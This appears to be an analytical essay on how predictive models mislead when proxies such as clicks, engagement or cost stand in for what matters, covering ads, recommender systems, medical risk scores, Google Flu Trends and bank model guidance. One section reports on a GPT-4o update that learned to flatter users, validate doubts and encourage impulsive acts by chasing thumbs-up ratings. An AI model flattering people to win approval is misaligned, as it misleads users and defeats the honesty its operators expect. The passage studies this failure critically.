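One participant described how such a prediction can fail once people act on it. Suppose that, in past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. A team could exploit this by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the team would have no reason to expect the usual gain on day 60. This is the problem Lucas described, except that here the firm's own staff change their behaviour.

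### Ads that people learn to ignore

The best-documented case of a short-run gain misleading a firm comes from Google's advertising experiments. Showing more ads on a page of search results usually brings in more money at first. But people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads, which the company's researchers call ads blindness. If an extra ad raises clicks by 10% and users later become 15% less likely to click, clicks fall to $1.10 \times 0.85 = 0.935$ of their original level, a loss of 6.5%.

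This learning is hard to measure, because comparing the two groups during the test mixes what users have learned with the direct effect of seeing different ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe two ways to separate them. One is to show both groups the same ads after the test, so that any remaining difference in clicking must come from what they saw before. The other gives results during the test. Each day, Google shows the new ads to a fresh random group that normally sees the old ones, and compares them with people who have seen the new ads for weeks. If 2.0% of the fresh group click and 1.9% of the long-exposed group do, the longer exposure has made people 5% less likely to click.

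The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along the curve

$$\text{change after } t \text{ days} = c\,\big(1 - e^{-kt}\big)$$

where $c$ is the final change and the learning rate $k$ was the same for all ten. The direction depended on quality. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to determined whether people became less willing to click or more so.

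Even Google had very little data for predicting these effects, because each data point was a study that usually lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues found that cross-validation could badly overstate a model's accuracy, because several studies had tested similar changes. Simple, interpretable models predicted new cases better. These models amounted to a modest theory of the customer, that good ads teach people to look at ads. They worked for many changes to the ads themselves, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict.

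Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for these long-run effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

### Facebook users who see no ads

Two experiments on Facebook seem to show the opposite. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American users, who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. After six weeks of recording, the extension hid 82% of the ads that one random group would have seen, but that group spent only 6% more time on Facebook over the next six weeks. The effect on engagement stayed small over 19 weeks.

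For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. These users clicked on fewer ads and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on the site. People therefore seem to care more about whether ads suit them than about how many they see. The researchers conclude that Facebook's reliance on advertising does not appear to exploit consumers, though they hold the quality of the other content constant.

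Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, four of whom worked for Meta, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw the usual ads. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum, between 5 and 100 dollars in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and told them some of the offers would be real. The median person without ads wanted 31.95 dollars and the median person with ads 31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

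The survey could have reliably detected a difference of about 10%, so a large effect on the typical user is unlikely. But it reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away.

These results are compatible with Google's because Google measured whether people kept clicking on ads, while the Facebook studies measured whether they kept using and valuing the site. Someone can stay on Facebook for years while ignoring every ad. Tolerance of ads also varies between services. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a long experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

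Firms can also use such experiments to train flexible learners. Snap, which runs Snapchat, hides certain kinds of ad from random groups of users and measures how much more they use the app. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap's models use the results to estimate each user's sensitivity to ads, for hundreds of millions of people every week. Because these estimates come from interventions, they avoid the confounding that would affect a model trained only on records of who saw which ads.

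### When engagement rises and benefit falls

Even a test that ran for years could mislead a firm that measured the wrong thing. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. For example, a firm might use clicks as a proxy for satisfaction, or the cost of a patient's health care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. Online platforms rely heavily on engagement (how much people use the service) because they can record it for everyone.

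In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos:

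- Each item tempts the impulsive self with probability $p$. If it does, the user goes on to the next item without thinking.
- Items have an average value of $v$ to the considered self for as long as it stays interested. After each item, it remains interested with probability $q$. Once its interest has gone, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Each item also uses up time that the user could have spent on something else, worth $W$.

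The considered self wants $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the user stays only for as long as each item tempts them into another, which adds $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ items. The average visit therefore has

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The considered self decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if it expects to benefit.

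Suppose $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform gradually makes its content more tempting:

| Chance that an item tempts the user ($p$) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (19 if the user still came) | 0 (−4 if the user still came) |

If a firm tests each version against the previous one and keeps whichever has longer visits, visits will grow from 10 items to 14 while the user's benefit falls from 5 to 1, and the user will quit after the next change. In this example, visits are longest, at 15 items, when $p$ is about 0.83 and the user gains nothing.

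Real users differ, so they wouldn't all leave at the same point. They may also need time to notice that they have stopped benefiting, so a short test of the last version could record visits of 19 items and look like a great success.

The firm cannot detect the problem from the length of visits. Starting from the first row, if it raises $q$ from 0.9 to 0.92 by finding content that holds people's considered interest for longer, visits lengthen to 12.5 items and the benefit rises to 6.25. If it instead raises $p$ to about 0.71, visits also lengthen to 12.5 items, but the benefit falls to 2.5. A larger test would measure visit length more precisely but would not show which change had lengthened the visits.

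Tempting content isn't always bad for people, because it may also be more valuable. If the average value of an item rises to 1.7 when $p$ rises to 0.5, the benefit goes up from 5 to 6.

The platform in this model wants to make its users happy but fails because it assumes that their choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. A firm with no theory of its customers still makes an assumption about them when it chooses what to maximise, and that assumption can be misspecified. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often real platforms fail in this way. It also treats what people want on reflection as what they really want, which some people would dispute.

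A coalition of 51 attorneys general, mostly from US states, alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and had misled the public about the risks. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a proposed settlement that includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American, and a settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. Gerut reports that the settlement charge reduced Meta's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 from $22.9 billion to $13 billion, while revenue grew by 26%.

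### Asking people what they want

One way to check a proxy is to ask people directly. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) did this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants first had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they hadn't reacted to such posts significantly more often.

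In an interview, each participant then arranged a feed from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put more trustworthy sources near the top and found their own feeds more satisfying.

This is weak evidence about what young people want from their own feeds. The participants arranged a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young activist, and the engagement-ranked feed was not personalised for anyone. Kim and colleagues also left out four people who showed no gap between their coins and their reactions, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. People may also ask for serious news partly because it sounds better.

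In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report a larger test at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They trained its ranking model on viewers' behaviour and on their answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The company asks the question on about 0.5% of video views, and under 2% of those requests get a response, so it has fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. The engineers therefore used the answers to train a separate part of the network, so that the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times would not outweigh them.

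They tested the new model for seven days on 5.1% of the traffic, in two parts of the service:

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |

So satisfaction and engagement can rise together, as they do in the model of the two selves when content improves. But a week is too short to show whether the gains last. The survey also covers only one video at a time, so it can miss a viewer who is satisfied with every video but regrets the evening spent watching them.

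Meta has begun to let Instagram users adjust their recommendations by describing what they want in their own words, and Facebook has a similar feature. Meta says that over 80% of those who engage with the Facebook version keep using it, although this figure also measures engagement.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI had trouble with direct feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

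The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest response wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.65. (OpenAI has not said what weights it used.)

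Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and attributes the model's behaviour to too much focus on short-term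 feedback.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the tests. The testers' doubts were more informative because they came from a different source. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

The case doesn't prove that the thumbs-up data caused the flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The flattery was obvious, so quick feedback helped the company correct the mistake within days. A smaller shift toward flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

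### Whether choices show what people want

There is a serious case for trusting what people do over what they say. Anyone can tell a researcher that they prefer documentaries, but watching one takes an hour they could have spent on something else. A platform that overrides its users' choices also substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Following those choices appears to help people, too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) than a list of bestsellers, although some people gained much more than others.

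However, economists usually infer consumer surplus from choices, so such estimates assume much of what the critics dispute. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, is more cautious. It measures how much extra viewing the recommendations generate but avoids precise claims about viewers' welfare, because the same choice can have different implications for welfare depending on the reason for it.

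People's choices can also conflict. Watching the next video is a choice, and so is deleting the app, setting a time limit or turning down 30 dollars to stay away for a month. In Facebook's long-running experiment, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than people who didn't, yet they wanted about as much money to give it up. In the browser-extension experiment, users who received other people's ads also spent less time on Facebook but didn't value it measurably less. Time spent and cash value both come from people's choices, so the principle that choices reveal preferences cannot settle which one a firm should maximise.

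An advantage of measuring benefit with a cash offer is that people consider the whole month instead of the next item. The measure is imperfect because someone with a compulsive habit might also demand a high price to give it up. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

Asking people is not always better than watching them, either. OpenAI's users stated their opinion with a thumbs-up, and they gave it to a model that flattered them. Like Kuaishou's survey, the buttons recorded a person's opinion of one item just after they had seen it. A firm that wants to know whether its customers are better off needs some evidence from later, when they have had time to change their minds or leave. The experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues broadly agreed that a platform can learn a great deal from even a few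 long experiments.

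## Why errors go unnoticed and who bears them

The fourth premise of the argument for danger is that a model's error will do harm before anyone notices it. This is seldom true of a single badly chosen ad. In other cases, it depends on how soon the real outcome is known and whether anyone compares it with the prediction. Before a model is used, its builders often have little more than its score on held-out data to judge it by, and many models with similarly good scores can differ in how safe they are.

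### Different models with the same score

A theory-driven model shows the problem most clearly. Suppose health officials count current infections during the first weeks of an epidemic. Almost everyone is still susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the SIR equation for infections reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma)\,I$$

The counts reveal the difference between the infection rate $\beta$ and the removal rate $\gamma$, but neither rate separately. Both of these versions match infections that grow by about 10% a day:

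| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Average length of an infection | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 days | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 days | 31% |

Holding out some of the early counts would not show which version is right, because both predict them equally well. An epidemiologist can find out by measuring how long patients stay infectious, because that duration determines $\gamma$. The constants in a neural network usually have no meaning outside the model, so its user does not know what else to measure.

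A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Breiman's 32 versions of one small network were an early example. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this a central concern for machine learning by showing that such models can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same designs from different random starting points, and models that tied on the held-out test gave different results on tests that imitated real conditions. Some of the tied models may be safe, but nobody can tell which ones from the held-out score.

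Researchers look for these differences with stress tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models, describes three kinds: comparing a model's accuracy across groups of patients, testing it on data from a different source, and changing one detail of a case to see whether the prediction changes in a way that makes no sense. Each test requires someone to guess beforehand which group, source or detail might matter, and that takes knowledge of the subject, even if nobody has written it as an equation.

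Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks that had already trained on many other tables of data. The three test datasets covered credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Every model scored lower on each dataset after a distribution shift. The group trained on real tables had the largest average drop, which was only about 0.019. But one model, LimiX, did worse after the shift than its score on familiar data would suggest. The result is indirect evidence of underspecification, because the models have different designs rather than being retrained copies of one.

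What counts as familiar is harder to know for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when users have different goals or interact with it differently. The paper compares checking such a model to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a finished product.

Monitoring a model's accuracy is hard when the true outcomes arrive late. The model's confidence, or how often several models agree, can be tracked instead, but *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that both signals can mislead after a distribution shift, because confidence may no longer track accuracy and agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. Its method compares a specialised model with a broadly trained one and generally estimates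 accuracy better than earlier methods, although the two models can still make the same mistake.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends went wrong for about two years, even though its estimates could be checked against true outcomes. The service used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that figure from surveillance reports, usually about two weeks late, and Google wanted to predict it sooner.

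To build Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and looked for the best matches. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If one irrelevant term in 100,000 happens to follow the flu season closely, the search will turn up 500 of them. The engineers found terms about high school basketball, which is also played in winter, and removed them by hand. They could not remove every term that followed winter instead of flu. In 2009 a new strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and the service missed it completely.

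Google updated the model that year and then made few changes to it until October 2013. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The error became widely known only in February 2013, when *Nature* reported that the service was predicting more than double the CDC's figure.

Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of the errors than newspaper stories about a bad flu season, which may have led healthy people to search but cannot explain two years of errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased flu searches even if the number of sick people stayed the same. Outside researchers found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from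 a cold, correlated closely with the service's errors. They could not confirm the explanation because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model.

Theory would have helped little here. No established equation links illness to searching, and an epidemic twice the real size is consistent with the SIR equations. A published list of terms might have revealed more accidental matches like basketball, but it would not have shown that people had started using the same terms for new reasons.

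Monitoring would have caught the error easily, because the true figure arrived every week and one week's error helped to predict the next week's. A simple projection from the CDC's late reports had an average error 36% lower than Google's. A model that combined those reports with Google's estimates had an error 52% lower than Google's, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues stress in *Twitter* (2014) that the service's problems are not inherent to big data. The damage was probably limited because the CDC kept reporting its own figures throughout.

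### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the pneumonia case, people noticed the error before any patient was exposed to it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

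Another team on the project was testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was really in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 11% of all the patients die, and that 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 8% for asthma patients is accurate and will pass a held-out test. But if a doctor sends them home because of that prediction, 20% of them will die. Treatment is a confounder here, as meals probably were in the glucose forecasts.

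The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma error too, so flexibility was not the cause. But with logistic regression, anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

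Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is both flexible and readable:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ records whether the patient died, and $g$ converts a probability into a score that the model can add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve of almost any shape for one measurement, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of measurements. People can plot every piece and read off how much it adds to a patient's risk. The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 measurements each, and 10.86% of the patients died. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest:

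| Model | AUC on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Readable curves | 0.854 |
| Readable curves with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the readable models were no less accurate. Their curves also showed other misleading patterns, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also received early or intensive treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease, and reports that nobody suspected the chest pain and heart disease patterns in the 1990s because the readable rules of the time did not include them. The old networks had probably learned those patterns as well, so the caution about unknown errors was justified.

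Another curve showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had entered zero when the rate was normal or when nobody had measured it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital recorded a healthy patient's actual rate, say 80, the model would be predicting in a range where it had no data.

The asthma error was caught because the model was readable and doctors know that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. That knowledge is much less than a functional form, but it helped only once somebody could see the rule that contradicted it. Monitoring would have revealed the error only by counting deaths among asthma patients sent home because of the model's predictions.

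A readable model still does not show what the correct weight is. An expert can set the weight on asthma to zero or make it positive, but the records contain few untreated asthma patients from whom to estimate it. Some surprising curves also don't need correcting. The uncorrected model is dangerous for a doctor to use, but Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that it suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual treatment.

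### Predicting cost instead of need

The third case went unnoticed for longer because the model performed its stated task well. Many American health systems buy software that identifies patients with complex needs, so that staff can give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used product of this kind, typical of an approach that affected millions of patients. They compared its risk scores with patients' health records and found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and had, for example, more signs of uncontrolled illness.

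The product predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients because access to care was unequal. For example, a health system might spend $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. If it offers extra help to anyone with an expected annual cost of at least $8,000, a White patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. Even a perfect forecast of cost would produce this result.

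Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Other hospitals may therefore have had a larger or smaller disparity.

The software uses cost as a proxy for need, and checking its predictions against actual costs cannot reveal a fault in the proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed even a stress test that compared the two groups if the test used costs.

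A readable model would probably have looked reassuring as well, because its curves would have correctly shown that older people and people with more illnesses cost more. Monitoring would have caught the error only if someone had recorded a direct measure of health and compared the groups on it. A simple theory of how illness leads to spending would have revealed the problem before anyone fitted a model, because illness leads to spending only when people can get to a doctor, and researchers already knew that access was unequal.

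Checking a prediction target for bias need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool for choosing among possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. With a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the tool could identify the least biased target. However, a person still had to propose the number of chronic conditions as a possible target.

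### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Opacity clearly contributed to only one of these three errors, which matters for the ethical dispute over black boxes. Critics of unexplained medical tools want each recommendation justified by the causes at work in the patient and the principles that lead from those causes to the advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) replies that medicine often fails to meet this standard itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Confidently held theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify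 its accuracy.

London is right about the history, and the copula shows that an explicable model can be badly wrong, but the comparison between a drug and a predictor is weak. Doctors trust a drug because researchers have run trials in which some people received it and others didn't, and measured what happened to them. Scoring a model on held-out records involves no such experiment. The pneumonia networks were the most accurate models available, and using them to choose treatment could have killed people.

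The argument is much stronger if "proven" means that a trial has compared patients whose doctors used the tool with patients whose doctors did not. Such a trial would have revealed the pneumonia error, but only by harming patients. It might have missed the health-cost error if the researchers had measured spending instead of health.

Aspirin acts on much the same chemistry in every hospital, while the pneumonia model depended on which patients doctors sent to intensive care and how clerks recorded a normal pulse. Those habits can change without anyone telling the model's users. Evidence that such a model is accurate therefore goes out of date sooner than evidence that a drug works, and someone has to keep retesting the model.

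Even an accurate tool helps only if clinicians act on it. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own, and the cases in which they follow a tool are random. If a black box is right in 92% of cases but they follow it only half the time, they will be right in 86%. If a readable tool is right in 90% and they follow it nine times in ten, they will be right in 89%. Real doctors may trust a readable tool when they shouldn't, so experiments are needed to find out whether readability improves their decisions.

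### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model would work. Rudin's main premise is that such a model usually exists. On tables of meaningful measurements, such as medical or criminal records, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. Rudin cites a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

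The second pneumonia study, where the readable curves scored highest, supports this premise. Breiman's hepatitis data are weak evidence against it, because the forest was compared with a logistic regression and nobody tried anything like the readable curves. The premise is less secure for photographs, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. No readable model comes close to AlphaFold's accuracy.

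Rudin also objects to the usual compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. The black box would be unnecessary if the simple model always agreed with it, and if the two agree on only 90% of patients, the other 10% receive an explanation for a decision the black box did not make. This is a good argument against treating such explanations as the real reasons, but they can still help people find errors. Even an imperfect explanation that mentioned asthma might have prompted somebody to investigate.

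The argument also assumes that people will read the model and recognise what is wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues' final model has 56 curves and surfaces, and a reader needs medical training to know which are suspicious. The health-cost software is a harder case because the mistake was in the choice of target, so a reader could have approved every curve without noticing it. Rudin's conclusion still seems right for decisions like the pneumonia one. If a readable model is equally accurate, using it gives an expert a chance to spot a fatal mistake with no loss of accuracy, though building and checking the model takes time and money.

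### Who gains and who pays

Rudin also argues that a company can profit from a secret model without being responsible for the quality of each prediction. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the model loses nothing.

Suppose a vendor earns $10 for each patient it scores, and an error costs one patient in 500 the equivalent of $10,000. The average harm is $20 per patient, twice the fee. The vendor still makes money unless the people harmed can trace their loss to the score and make the vendor pay.

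The charge applies only if the seller earns its fee whether or not the prediction is right, somebody else bears the loss, and the loss is hard to trace. All three conditions seem to hold for the health-cost software. If staff did not call a patient about extra help, the patient had no obvious way to learn that a score was the reason. The vendor may not have known about the disparity either, so the charge is about incentives and need not imply bad faith.

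They do not hold everywhere. Google gave away its flu estimates and was itself embarrassed when they were wrong. The pneumonia researchers had no product to sell, and chose a less accurate model to protect patients. A website that misjudges its ads mostly loses its own money, although its users may be harmed by a badly chosen proxy. The banks that relied on the Gaussian copula lost heavily, but so did others who had trusted the ratings.

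The copula, whose equation was public, also shows that strangers can bear a model's losses even when its functional form is known. Secrecy makes a loss harder to trace, but this can happen just as easily with a published formula if the people who profit from it have no reason to question it.

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, described this bias in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They observed that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may even conclude that the model is safe because its results look favourable. They therefore wanted "effective challenge" from people with the skill to find faults, the standing to have them fixed, and no stake in the result.

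### What bank supervisors mean by conceptual soundness

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to compare a model's output with real outcomes, keep monitoring it as conditions changed, and evaluate its "conceptual soundness", which meant examining its design. For this last check, a bank should have documented evidence for the model's theory, assumptions, data and calculations, and should compare them with alternative theories. It should also feed in extreme values to find where the model breaks down, and justify any proxy in the data.

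The regulators wrote that good results on held-out data "are not substitutes for back-testing", which compares forecasts with what happened in a later or otherwise separate period. They also said validation is especially important in good economic times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. They did not prohibit flexible learners or demand a causal mechanism, but a serious review following this guidance would have questioned default rates drawn from a decade of rising house prices. However, the guidance came after the crisis and applied to banks, not rating agencies.

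It is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the term "conceptual soundness" but asks less of theory:

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
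|---|---|---|
| Theory behind the model | Document it and compare it with alternatives | May be important for some models; for others, measures of interpretability or comparison with another model may be more practical |
| Back-testing | Held-out results cannot replace it | One of several ways to compare predictions with outcomes |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |

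The regulators also state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. "Require" is therefore too strong a word for what supervisors now expect. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The new guidance covers conventional machine-learning models, such as a random forest that scores loans. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this exclusion for leaving bankers to work out the hardest questions themselves.

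The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on artificial intelligence, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the consequences of a failure rather than the technology's sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that helps staff write drafts. That fits the evidence from medicine, where logistic regression made the same asthma error as the more flexible models. But the framework is advice to examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

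Allowing banks to check some models by comparing them with other models instead of with theory is reasonable, since no theory of loan repayment is as secure as the theory of the pendulum. The risk is that a bank will compare two models fitted to the same records. Two models trained on records from the years before the subprime crisis, for example, would probably both have rated the loans safe. The 2011 guidance warned banks not to take false comfort from such agreement. The 2026 version still tells banks to consider whether several models rely on the same data and assumptions, but it lets each bank decide how thoroughly to check.

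## Combining theory with flexible learning

When two models make the same mistake because their shared records have gaps, theory can sometimes supply the missing information, even if the theory is too incomplete to make a prediction alone. A hybrid model uses theory for the parts of a problem that people understand and a flexible learner for the rest. The glucose simulator with adjustable constants and the climate emulator that treated clear and cloudy skies separately were both hybrid models.

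### Learning the curves inside a theory of choice

Expected utility theory values a lottery at $\sum_i u(z_i)\,p_i$, where $u(z_i)$ is how much the prize $z_i$ is worth to the person, and prospect theory replaces each probability $p_i$ with a weight $\pi(p_i)$. Neither theory specifies the exact shape of its functions, so economists usually pick a convenient formula with one or two constants. If the predictions are poor, the theory may be wrong, or the economists may have picked the wrong formula.

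Joshua Peterson and colleagues separated these two explanations in 2021, as Liang describes, by having neural networks learn the curves:

1. One network takes a prize and returns its worth, $u(z)$.
2. In the prospect theory version, another network takes a probability and returns its weight, $\pi(p)$.
3. The theory's equation, which training cannot alter, combines these numbers into a value for each lottery.
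4. The model compares the two lotteries on offer and predicts a choice, and training adjusts the networks to reduce the error.

The curves can take almost any shape, but a $50 prize must have the same value in every lottery, and a 10% chance must always have the same weight.

Learning whole curves takes far more data than estimating two constants. Peterson's team collected choices online for more than 13,000 problems. An earlier competition had used 150, according to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*.

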